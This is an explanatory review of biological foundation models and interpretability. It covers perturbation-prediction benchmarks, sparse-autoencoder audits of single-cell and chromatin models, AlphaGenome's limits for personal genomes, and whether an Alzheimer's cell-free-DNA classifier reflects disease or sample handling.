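In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep-learning models predict the effects of knockdowns and other perturbations. In one experiment, they trained the models on data from K562 cells in which single genes or pairs of genes had been turned up, then tested their predictions for new pairs. The baseline added the effects of turning up each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises gene X by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts 1.5 for the pair. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this baseline.

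The additive method can't predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no one has perturbed before, so for those cases the researchers used two other baselines, a simple linear model and the average response to other perturbations. No deep-learning model consistently beat these baselines. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* (Csendes and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the average of the training examples outperformed scGPT and scFoundation.

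These studies support Kendiukhov's finding that simple baselines are hard to beat, but they don't test his explanation. A model could predict the effects of knockdowns poorly even if its attention weights matched real regulation, or predict them well using information stored elsewhere in the model.

#### Disputed measures and newer models

In the main reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that common measures can favour a baseline that uses no information about the perturbation. Suppose a knockdown changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 1 unit each. A baseline that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. A model that predicts all 10 changes correctly on average, but with errors of 0.15 on every gene, has a total squared error of 22.5. The baseline scores better, although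 only the model identifies the affected genes. Giving more weight to genes that change can reverse this ranking.

This is a good objection to comparisons with an average or with no change. It is weaker against the additive baseline, which uses the measured effects of both genes to make specific predictions.

Newer models, such as the Arc Institute's State (Adduri and colleagues, 2025), also learn from different data. State learns from more than 100 million perturbed cells as well as unperturbed ones, and its developers report that it outperforms simple baselines. It mainly predicts how a known perturbation will affect a new type of cell. This is easier than predicting the effect of a gene no one has perturbed, but it is useful for drug research, where a company may have data from a cell line and want to predict the response in a patient's tissue.

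### Evidence of usable structure

A model that fails to beat a baseline may still have learned something. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, trained autoencoders on cell embeddings from scGPT and scVI. To find out which genes drive a feature, they matched a cell where the feature is active with the most similar cells where it is inactive. They then replaced the active cell's expression values with those of a matched cell, one gene at a time, and recorded how much the feature weakened. This tests each gene's effect on the feature, whereas comparing average expression would also pick up genes that merely vary with it.

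An immunologist examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which, and could interpret more of the features. Some corresponded to cell types, such as cytotoxic lymphocytes, and others to processes, such as the secretion of signalling molecules. However, nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automated search of known pathways. The study used one expert and few examples, so its finding that features are easier to interpret than neurons is more reliable than any exact rate of interpretability.

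The features kept most of the information in the scGPT embeddings. A classifier trained on them identified cell types with 86% accuracy, compared with 87% for one trained on the model's neurons. For the stage of cell division, which had three possible answers, the accuracies were only 49% and 48%, so the embedding itself may lack an easily readable signal. Claye and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a second collection of immune cells and recovered some similar features, more often for scVI than for scGPT.

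Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied Cell2Sentence, a language model that receives a cell as a written list of gene names. They traced its classification of one endothelial cell, a type that lines blood vessels, to features that respond to three genes known to be important in such cells. But only 7 of 20 randomly chosen features corresponded to particular genes or gene families. Others responded to fragments of names, such as the "20" in ZBTB20 or a "2" at the end of a gene's name. Someone who labels a feature from a few example genes could therefore mistake a spelling pattern for a biological one.

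#### The map of blood-cell development

Kendiukhov himself makes the strongest claim of usable structure. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that scGPT contains a compact map of how stem cells develop into different blood cells. He extracted fixed matrices from scGPT's attention heads and trained a small network to convert their output into 10 numbers per cell. He trained the network to make distances between cells match the number of developmental steps between their types.

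He tested the result on 88 splits of the data with held-out donors. Each method ordered cells from immature to mature. The extracted map had an average rank correlation of 0.439 with the known order, regardless of direction. Palantir, a standard program for this purpose, was the best outside method at 0.331. The map also distinguished two kinds of T cell with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.849 for scVI, but raw expression was slightly better at identifying developmental stages.

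Part of the small network's advantage over Palantir may come from its training on the developmental tree, which Palantir did not have. A network trained directly on raw expression is a fairer comparison. It was better than the small network at identifying stages but worse at separating closely related cell types, which suggests that scGPT adds some information, though less than the comparison with Palantir implies.

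An automated search also tried dozens of possible maps before finding this one, which increases the chance of a lucky result. Kendiukhov reduced that risk by testing the map on other data. The result replicated on new cells and on a separate panel from seven cohorts, but not on a small lung panel. The finding is compatible with his negative results, because a model can organise cells by maturity without encoding which gene causes a cell to mature.

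### Choosing drug targets

A drug target has to influence the disease, not just change along with it. For example, a company might want to counteract an overactive gene in an inflammatory disease and use a single-cell model's attention scores to find the genes most strongly linked to it. If the scores mostly reflect how variable each gene is, the company will get a similar list for almost any starting gene. It can check this easily by repeating the search with unrelated genes and ranking the same candidates by variance.

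The company also needs to know whether to block or activate the target. The direction of change predicted by Kendiukhov's circuit tracing matched knockdown experiments 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Predictions this accurate could help the company choose an experiment, but they are not reliable enough for choosing a drug.

Single-cell models can still propose good candidates. Theodoris and colleagues used Geneformer to simulate removing genes and looked for those whose removal shifted diseased heart cells towards a healthy state. When they knocked out two of the proposed genes in laboratory-grown heart tissue with a disease-causing mutation, the tissue contracted more strongly. This experiment is much better evidence for those two targets than any attention map, because it tested the effect directly. To find out whether Geneformer improved the search, the researchers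 would also have needed to test a similar number of genes chosen by a simple baseline.

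## Gene-regulation models: differences between tissues and between people

A variant in regulatory DNA can raise a gene's activity in one cell type and have no effect in another, because different cells use different stretches of the same genome. Its effect can also depend on a person's other variants. If a patient already lacks the motif that switches an enhancer on, a second change in that enhancer may do nothing. A laboratory using a gene-regulation model to interpret a patient's variant therefore needs a prediction for the right tissue and the patient's own sequence. But developers have trained most of these models on data from cell lines and whole tissues, and on a single reference genome.

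### From Enformer to AlphaGenome 2

Enformer, AlphaGenome's predecessor at DeepMind, takes in about 197,000 letters of DNA and predicts 5,313 tracks (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*). A track is the signal that one experiment would produce along the sequence in one tissue or cell type, and Enformer gives one value for every 128 letters. Researchers score a variant by in-silico mutagenesis, which compares the predicted tracks with and without the variant. If the liver track at a gene falls from 40 to 30 and the brain track stays at 5, the model predicts that the variant lowers the gene's activity in the liver but not in the brain.

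AlphaGenome takes in about five times as much DNA as Enformer and predicts some tracks letter by letter. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, published in *Nature*, reports that the model matched or beat the strongest outside model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. Even with the longer input, the model still has limited ability to predict the effects of regulatory elements more than 100,000 letters away, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's AlphaGenome predicts how small DNA changes affect genes*.

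AlphaGenome also has trouble distinguishing closely related cell types. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues address this in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* by adding a second input, called the condition. It is a list of numbers that represents a tissue, cell type or cell state. The condition changes how the network processes the sequence from the earliest layers, so the same motif can have more influence in an immune cell than in a neuron. Researchers can choose a condition from a catalogue or compute one from RNA measurements. A few dozen cells are enough, according to AGI's *AlphaGenome 2, l'IA che studia gli effetti del Dna sulle cellule* (2026), and the model needs no retraining. The model can also predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run on a given cell type, but an auditor can't check the prediction until someone runs the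 experiment.

In DeepMind's test on 28 types of immune cell, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for the first version. AGI also reports that AlphaGenome 2 identified the direction of the effect correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 23% for the first version. Random guessing would get about half of the directions right, so a variant probably had to meet some other condition as well to be counted as correct.

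Gayoso and colleagues describe the improvement as a doubling of recall at 90% precision. If the 30% refers to that setting, then out of 1,000 causal variants the model would find 300, along with about 33 false ones, and miss 700. A high score would be useful evidence, but a low score would be weak evidence that a variant is harmless. In a patient's genome, where a much smaller share of variants is causal, the same threshold would produce a higher proportion of false positives. The labels are uncertain too, because studies that link variants to gene activity can't clearly separate a causal variant from nearby variants inherited with it.

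AGI describes two examples of why the cell matters. A variant associated with severe Covid-19 had a larger predicted effect in activated T cells than in resting ones, so a prediction for resting cells could have missed it. The other example concerns inflammatory bowel disease. In 2024, James Lee's group at the Francis Crick Institute identified a variant that raises the activity of the gene ETS2 in certain immune cells of the gut. The experiments took 18 months, and AlphaGenome 2 reproduced key parts of the finding in half an hour. Because the researchers already knew the answer, this example does not show how often the model would propose a wrong mechanism.

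### Cell lines and primary tissue in EpiBERT

Cell lines grow indefinitely in laboratory dishes, which makes them convenient but changes their gene regulation. *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?* (ICML 2026) points out that developers train gene-regulation models mostly on cell lines, while researchers routinely apply the models to living tissue. It reports an audit of one such model, EpiBERT, that looked in the model's activations for the difference between cell lines and living tissue.

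EpiBERT takes in DNA and the results of ATAC-seq, an experiment that maps which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in a sample of cells. Javed, Weingarten and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-modal transformer for cell type-agnostic regulatory predictions*, pretrained it by hiding parts of this map and having the network predict them. Because the DNA and the map are separate inputs, an auditor can change only the map and keep the DNA the same.

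The audit used six matched conditions from the blood, liver and lymph lineages to compare cell lines with primary tissue, which comes directly from a body. The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders on the model's layers and gave each feature a Context Divergence Score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models*, another account of the audit, defines this score as a contrastive t-statistic. In its standard form, the statistic for feature i is

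tᵢ = (mean of hᵢ in tissue − mean of hᵢ in cell lines) / SE

where hᵢ is the feature's strength and SE is the standard error of the difference. If a feature averages 0.8 in tissue and 0.5 in cell lines, with a standard error of 0.05, it scores 6.

The researchers counted only features that passed a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Testing 10,000 features, for instance, would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000005. The count rose 3.8-fold, from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one. Each count depends on the amount of data, because more data reduces the standard error and makes even tiny differences significant. The increase is better evidence than either count alone if the researchers used the same amount of data and dictionary size at each layer.

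*Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, a third account, reports that the features were enriched for transcription factors that define each lineage: HNF4A and FOXA2 in liver, SPI1 and RUNX1 in blood, and EBF1 and PAX5 in lymph. This supports a biological interpretation, but the features do not necessarily reflect growth in a dish. They could also reflect the mix of cell types, since a piece of liver contains several and a cell line only one, or tumour biology, since many cell lines come from tumours. These explanations are hard to separate with only six conditions.

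#### Diagnosing a model and correcting it

Ablating the selected features had a large standardized effect, with a Cohen's d of 1.79. Cohen's d is the average change divided by its spread, so a high value means that the effect was consistent, but the predictions may have changed only slightly. An average change of 0.018 with a spread of 0.010 gives a d of 1.8, and so does a change 100 times larger with 100 times the spread.

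The researchers then tried to shift predictions from one context to the other by steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations. Steering closed 11.2% of the prediction gap, 4.5 times as much as a random direction (about 2.5%). If the model predicted an openness of 10 for a site in a liver cell line and 20 for the same site in liver tissue, steering would raise the cell-line prediction to about 11.1, and a random direction would raise it to about 10.2.

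The comparison with a random direction is the most useful result for diagnosing the model, because it supports the claim that EpiBERT's activations contain information about context that affects its output. Steering is less useful for correcting the model. With 88.8% of the difference remaining, a steered prediction is still much closer to the cell line than to the tissue. The context may act differently at different sites, which a single direction can't reproduce, or it may affect the output through parts of the network that steering leaves unchanged.

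If the gap is between EpiBERT's two predictions, closing all of it could still give a wrong answer, because the model's prediction for tissue may be wrong. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* presents steering as a way to adapt the model to different tissues, but an 11.2% correction is too small for that. A laboratory that has a sample of the relevant tissue would probably do better to run ATAC-seq on it and give EpiBERT the result.

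### Ranking genes and ranking people

A model can correctly rank the genes within one genome by activity and still rank people in the wrong order for every gene. In this invented example, each entry gives the measured activity followed by the predicted activity.

| Gene | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 110 | 100 / 100 | 110 / 90 |
| B | 45 / 55 | 50 / 50 | 55 / 45 |
| C | 9 / 11 | 10 / 10 | 11 / 9 |

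Within each person, the model correctly ranks A above B and B above C, so its rank correlation across genes is 1. For each gene, it ranks Ana highest and Cara lowest, which reverses the measured order, so its correlation across people is −1. Ranking the genes is easier than ranking the people because A is about ten times as active as C, whereas each gene's activity differs by only about a fifth between people.

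Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They used genome sequences from 421 people and measurements of gene activity in cell lines grown from those people's white blood cells. They studied 3,259 genes whose activity was known to vary with a nearby variant. For each person and gene, they inserted the person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence, ran the model on both chromosome copies and averaged the results.

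Enformer's average correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes was 0.55. Across people, its correlations for individual genes centred near zero, as did those of Basenji2, ExPecto and Xpresso.

The average correlation was near zero, but some genes had strong positive correlations and others had strong negative ones, so the average doesn't show that the models barely responded to the variants. For genes with negative correlations, the models had probably detected the variant that mattered but predicted its effect in the wrong direction. Genes with strong known genetic effects had correlations further from zero, but these were no more likely to be positive. Predictions from different models also often conflicted. For the gene SNHG5, correlations were negative for Enformer, Basenji2 and ExPecto but positive for Xpresso.

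The data did contain a signal that the deep-learning models missed. Huang and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each gene, using the number of copies of each nearby variant that a person carried. These linear models explained much more of the variation between people than the deep-learning models did, even when restricted to the stretch of DNA that Enformer receives. Unlike the deep-learning models, they had been trained on data from people in this dataset and could not be applied to new genes, so the researchers treated them as a minimum standard rather than as competitors.

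*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* also found errors in the predicted direction of variants' effects on expression, using data from 839 people in the ROSMAP study. It attributes these errors to the models' poor representation of how motifs combine. For a patient, a prediction in the wrong direction could be worse than none, because overactive and underactive genes may need opposite treatments.

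### Training on personal genomes

A model trained on a reference genome receives only one version of each gene. It can learn why one gene is more active than another, but it has no examples of how the same gene behaves in people with different variants. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, a review, gives this as the reason such models do better on tests that compare genes than on tests that compare people.

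One possible remedy is to fine-tune the model on people's own genomes and gene activity. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* reports that this improved Enformer's predictions for people outside the training set, but only to about the level of linear models. Adding more people brought diminishing returns, probably because people share so many variants. One advantage of the fine-tuned models for interpretation is that the variants with large effects on their predictions were more likely to lie in sites that transcription factors occupy.

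*Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* fine-tuned Enformer on blood samples from up to 670 people, one gene at a time for about 300 genes. Fine-tuning improved predictions for new people but not for new genes.

*BEND 2.0* (2026) found the same limit with simple linear predictors, using 729 people and 557 genes on chromosome 22. To isolate the contribution of personal DNA, the researchers repeated the training after shuffling genomes among people from the same population and calculated

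gain = ρ(correct DNA) − ρ(shuffled DNA)

where ρ is the average correlation across people within each gene. At genes used in training, the gain was 0.036 with 1,000 letters of DNA and 0.062 with 8,000. In new gene regions, the gain from 8,000 letters was practically zero.

These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model which common variants accompany higher or lower activity of a particular gene. This has limited value for a patient with a rare disease, whose causal variant may not appear in the training data. The set of common variants also differs between ancestries.

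AlphaGenome, too, was trained on human and mouse reference genomes, according to its model card on Hugging Face. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026), a commentary, lists the combined effects of variants in personal genomes among the model's remaining limitations.

AlphaGenome 2 also learned from reference genomes, but Gayoso and colleagues added a step to its training. They trained eight versions of the model, then trained a final one to reproduce the eight versions' average predictions on randomly mutated sequences. The final model's targets for these sequences were therefore other models' predictions, not measurements from people with those mutations. Averaging can reduce errors that differ between the eight versions but not errors they share. The improvement on immune cells is evidence that AlphaGenome 2 predicts the effects of single variants better. A test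 like the one Enformer failed is needed to show whether it can rank people correctly for a given gene.

### The variant impact score and clinical use

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas*, released in September 2026, contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. It also introduces the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which combines AlphaGenome's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, a model of changes to proteins. The Atlas breaks each score down into contributions from processes such as splicing, the cutting and rejoining of RNA.

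A variant has the same AVI score in every patient, whichever tissue the disease affects. The atlas also gives predictions for individual tissues, so a researcher can look up the relevant one. But these predictions treat each variant on its own and can't account for the other variants a patient carries.

Some mechanisms, such as changes to splicing, are easier to check than others. In the rare-disease case that Laura Covill's team helped to solve, the model predicted that a variant in the gene DNM1 created a false splice site and lengthened the protein, and laboratory experiments confirmed this. Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter instead used the atlas to group rare variants by predicted effect in more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, and found 22% more associations in non-coding DNA. Such a study can tolerate many wrong predictions because it combines evidence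 from thousands of people, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a single variant.

Žiga Avsec told Google that, in early analyses, AlphaGenome was highly accurate for variants with strongly predicted effects, but he did not give a figure. He told Scientific American that the model can't predict from a genome how a disease will manifest. AlphaGenome 2 does not yet replace the first version because it needs more computing power, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils AlphaGenome 2 to predict the impact of genetic variants*. Google DeepMind repeats that AlphaGenome is not approved for clinical use and adds that the atlas, which includes the AVI score, is no substitute for professional medical advice or diagnosis.

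## An Alzheimer's blood test: disease signal or sampling artefact

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Most of it comes from blood cells, but a small part comes from organs such as the brain, so a blood sample could carry signs of a brain disease. Prima Mente, an AI company that studies neurodegenerative disease, built a foundation model of this DNA, used it to detect Alzheimer's disease, and then worked with Goodfire to find out how the model did so. Their joint account, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), reports that the classifier relied mainly on fragment length. Disease can change fragment length, but so can the way a clinic or laboratory handles the blood.

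### What the fragments record

Enzymes have difficulty cutting the DNA wrapped around nucleosomes, so most cuts fall in the linker DNA between them. According to *Genomics and Epigenomics Approaches for the Quantification of Circulating Tumor DNA*, the most common fragment length in healthy people is about 167 letters, of which 147 wrap around the nucleosome and 20 belong to the linker. In much shorter fragments, enzymes have also cut into the wrapped part. Length also depends on how the cell died. *Pre-analytical storage effects on ALU- and LINE1-derived cell-free DNA biomarkers* reports that apoptosis, a cell's orderly self-destruction, typically releases fragments of 180 to 200 letters, while necrosis in tumours releases more varied and generally longer ones.

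Methylation is a chemical tag that cells attach to some of the Cs in their DNA. It helps control which genes are active, so its pattern differs between cell types and can indicate which type a DNA fragment came from. Suppose neurons carry the tag on 90% of the Cs in one region and blood cells carry it on 10%. If fragments of that region in a blood sample carry it on 12% of their Cs on average, neurons contributed 2.5% of the fragments, because 0.025 × 90 + 0.975 × 10 = 12. Researchers call this calculation cell-type deconvolution.

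### Pleiades and its classifier

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, comes in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports a proprietary training set of 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token is either a DNA letter or a mark for a methyl group. Pleiades learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences.

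Prima Mente built its Alzheimer's classifier using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been clinically diagnosed with the disease. The samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments. The researchers kept those from regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. A second network merged the fragments' Pleiades embeddings into one per region, then merged those into one per person, which it used to predict the diagnosis. The classifier therefore had only 81 labelled examples to learn from, one per person.

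The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when combined with protein measurements. It does not define the rate, which could be accuracy, AUROC or the share of patients detected. A DNA test would have to compete with protein tests already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared four Alzheimer's blood tests by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). The first, cleared in May 2025, uses the ratio of two proteins to assess whether a patient has amyloid plaques in the brain.

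### From probes to nine features

Goodfire began by training probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the disease classifier. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. The length result is weak evidence about the diagnosis, because even an untrained network would probably encode length.

To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution to its features. This method usually scores a feature by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the output changes with it. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all of them correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

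A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it only approximates what would happen if a feature were removed. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions that the team also ablated the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no figures. A feature that correlates with fragment length may also be responding to something else that varies with length, such as cell type. The researchers could test this by trimming letters from the ends of fragments, keeping the proportion of methylated Cs the same, and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

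They also reduced the fragment embeddings to three dimensions, where the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. Goodfire suggests that the model represents lengths near 147 and 167 letters in more detail, based on how sharply the curve bends there. Its account is inconsistent, placing a minimum of curvature at 167 letters in one passage and a peak there in another. Also, 167 is the most common length, so training would favour precision there even if that length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

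### Eleven measurements in place of a large model

The researchers then used distillation, which replaces a large model with a small one that people can inspect. In each of 354 regions, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. For each person and each measure, they then replaced the values with their ranks across the regions.

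They then drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the training group in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. They kept the 11 measurements that their procedure selected in at least 90 of the 100 samples. A logistic regression combined these into a probability of Alzheimer's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁r₁ + … + b₁₁r₁₁))

Here r₁ to r₁₁ are a person's 11 ranked measurements, and the b values are weights learned from the training group. An auditor can check every weight and test whether storage changes any of the 11 measurements, which is far easier than auditing 7 billion parameters.

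Distillation usually means training a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs. Goodfire reports how well the regression predicts the diagnosis, but not how often it agrees with Pleiades. The regression could therefore predict the diagnosis well without describing what Pleiades does.

The bootstrap also tests only whether a measurement is stable within one group of people. If none of the 2,478 candidates were related to the disease, about 25 would still differ between patients and controls at the 1% significance level. A bootstrap sample of 81 contains about 51 different people from the same group, so many of these chance differences would recur across samples. The effect of a confounder that affected the whole group would recur in almost every sample.

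### Twenty-five people from another cohort

The researchers tested the regression on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate cohort that differed from the first in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in sample collection and sequencing. For comparison, they applied the same selection procedure to methylation measurements and cell-type deconvolution.

| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
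|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and deconvolution | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are too wide to establish Goodfire's conclusion that length generalises better than the previously reported types of measurement. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with both having a true AUROC of 0.7.

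The width comes from the number of people. Suppose the 25 were 12 patients and 13 controls. They form 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 means that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. If one patient who had outscored every control instead scored below them all, the AUROC would fall by 13/156, to 0.70. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC A, with m patients and n controls, is

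SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random patients both outscore the same control, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one patient outscores two random controls. With A = 0.78, Q₁ is 0.639 and Q₂ is 0.684, so

SE² = (0.172 + 11 × 0.031 + 12 × 0.075) / 156 ≈ 0.0091

and the standard error is about 0.095. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.97, close to the published one. To narrow it to 0.05 on each side, a study would need about 164 patients and 164 controls.

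Two methods can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to examine the difference directly. The same formula gives the methylation AUROC a standard error of 0.117. If the errors of the two AUROCs were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have a standard error of 0.151 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.53, which includes zero. But both methods scored the same 25 people, so their errors may be positively correlated, which would narrow the interval. It would exclude zero if the correlation were above about 0.4. The researchers could settle this with a paired test on the individual scores.

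The advantage of the combined models is even less certain. The increase from 0.78 to 0.84 amounts to about 9 more correct pairs out of 156, and a single patient can change more pairs than that. All six models also used the same 25 people, so the highest score is probably somewhat optimistic.

The final classifier had an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62) on a Parkinson's disease dataset. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and might help tell the two diseases apart. The result does count against a general signal of neurodegeneration, but a classifier that had learned a handling artefact would also score about 0.5 on any dataset in which patients' and controls' blood was handled the same way. To show that the test can distinguish the diseases, the researchers would need to compare Alzheimer's patients with Parkinson's patients directly.

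### How cells die, or how laboratories handle blood

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the disease "because it tracks real pathology, or because it correlates with confounders". A biological explanation is plausible. Many of the 11 selected measurements count fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, and they come from regions associated with both brain and immune cells. If Alzheimer's changes how these cells die or how enzymes in the blood cut their DNA, fragment lengths would change too. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a review, describes an earlier comparison in which patients and healthy people had similar amounts of cell-free DNA but different fragmentation patterns. That supports the biological explanation, though it also makes the finding less novel.

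Delays before processing can also change fragment lengths. Berman, Erdman and colleagues studied blood from 89 patients with neuroendocrine cancer in *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* (2026). Samples from the hospital near the laboratory waited at most 6 hours at room temperature, while those from other cities waited up to 24. More than 40% of the samples that waited 6 to 24 hours had an excess of fragments between 1,000 and 4,000 letters long, and the promptly processed samples did not. These long fragments contained no detectable tumour DNA, which suggests they had leaked from blood cells in the tube.

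The leak could affect a test of short fragments by diluting them with long ones. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 fragments in a fresh sample are short. If blood cells in the tube then release 25 long fragments, the short share falls from 20% to 16%. If this happens only to the controls, the patients will appear to have a larger share of short fragments. A longer delay for the patients would have the opposite effect, so delay can explain an excess of short fragments in Alzheimer's patients only if the controls' blood waited longer.

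Berman and colleagues also found fragments shorter than 145 letters in many cancer patients and judged them to be biological. This favours a biological explanation for the Alzheimer's result, but not necessarily one specific to Alzheimer's. The short fragments came from blood cells as well as tumours, and similar patterns occur in lupus, an inflammatory disease, so the fragments may reflect inflammation in general. If so, a test developed on Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls could give a false positive for someone with an infection.

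Tubes and extraction kits are other possible sources of error. In *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018) used seven commercial kits to extract DNA from one pool of plasma, the liquid part of blood, and found that fragment size varied significantly between kits. Among 219 clinical samples, the median share of DNA in short fragments was 82.5% in archived plasma and 91.1% in promptly processed plasma. The two sets of samples came from different groups of patients, so handling may not explain the whole difference.

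Tube type made no significant difference in their test of 23 healthy volunteers. Short fragments made up 87% of the DNA from ordinary tubes processed within an hour, and 88% and 90% from tubes with a preservative kept for 24 and 72 hours. The result shows that the preservative worked, but they did not test ordinary tubes left unprocessed for a day. *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* reports that DNA from blood cells contaminates plasma when ordinary tubes are left for more than 6 hours.

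After extraction, a laboratory attaches adapters to the fragments so that a machine can sequence them, a step called library preparation. *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA sequencing* (Wang, Mennea and colleagues, 2025) compared nine library kits on blood from the same 10 healthy donors. One kit captured more fragments of 50 to 99 letters, and another captured fewer fragments shorter than 150 letters. The analysis software's settings affected measured lengths more than the kits did, and with the best settings the kits gave similar length profiles. Yet 430 samples from healthy people in seven published studies still differed in ways associated with the study and the kits it had used.

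#### Do the safeguards exclude an artefact?

Ranking the measurements within each person removes some artefacts. If three regions have short-fragment shares of 20%, 15% and 10%, and leaked DNA reduces them all by a fifth, they become 16%, 12% and 8%, and their order stays the same. But leaked DNA may not affect every region equally. If it reduced only the first share, from 20% to 14%, the first two regions would swap places. This can happen because enzymes cut some regions more readily than others, and the regions they cut most readily differ between cell types.

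The second cohort, OPTIMA, is a better safeguard. A difference in how patients' and controls' samples were handled in the first study would inflate the result on OPTIMA only if OPTIMA had a similar difference. Differences between the two cohorts would tend to lower the AUROC. But the safeguard is incomplete if both studies recruited patients through clinics and controls through research visits, with different routines for drawing blood. OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, so the two cohorts may share local practices.

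Matching patients and controls in the first cohort removed age and sex as alternative explanations. *The impact of preanalytical variables on the analysis of cell-free DNA* lists many more influences on cell-free DNA, including exercise, infection, diabetes and medical treatment. Alzheimer's patients may differ from healthy volunteers in several of these.

### Experiments that could decide

If staff logged when they drew and processed each sample, the easiest check is to compare the delays for patients and controls, then repeat the analysis on samples with similar delays. The researchers could also probe the Pleiades embeddings for the delay or the sequencing batch. The classifier could have used either one if it differed by diagnosis.

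A small laboratory experiment would test the 11 measurements directly. The researchers could draw several tubes of blood from each volunteer, process them after 1, 6 and 24 hours, with and without preservative, and then use different extraction and library kits on the same plasma. If one person's score varied as much as the average gap between patients and controls, handling alone could produce the result. If the scores barely changed, these explanations would be much less likely.

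Methylation could help identify which cells the short fragments came from, because Pleiades' data record the methylation and length of each fragment. An excess of short fragments from neurons would support a link to brain disease, whereas an excess from blood cells would leave inflammation and sample handling as possible causes.

Showing that the test is clinically useful would require a larger study in which staff handle every sample the same way, mix patients and controls within each laboratory batch, and don't know the diagnoses. The study should include people with other dementias and inflammatory illnesses, fix the regression's weights in advance, and test whether fragment length adds anything to the protein tests that doctors can already order.

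Goodfire says that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow, but neither company appears to have published a larger test of the length finding. The 2026 ICML conference accepted a paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*. The abstract covers genome annotation and cell-free DNA tasks but gives no result for Alzheimer's, so acceptance doesn't show that reviewers examined the blood test. GEN reports that Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites that aims to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Transport and processing are likely to differ between sites, so SANDBOX could test the artefact explanation if each site records when it draws and processes the blood.

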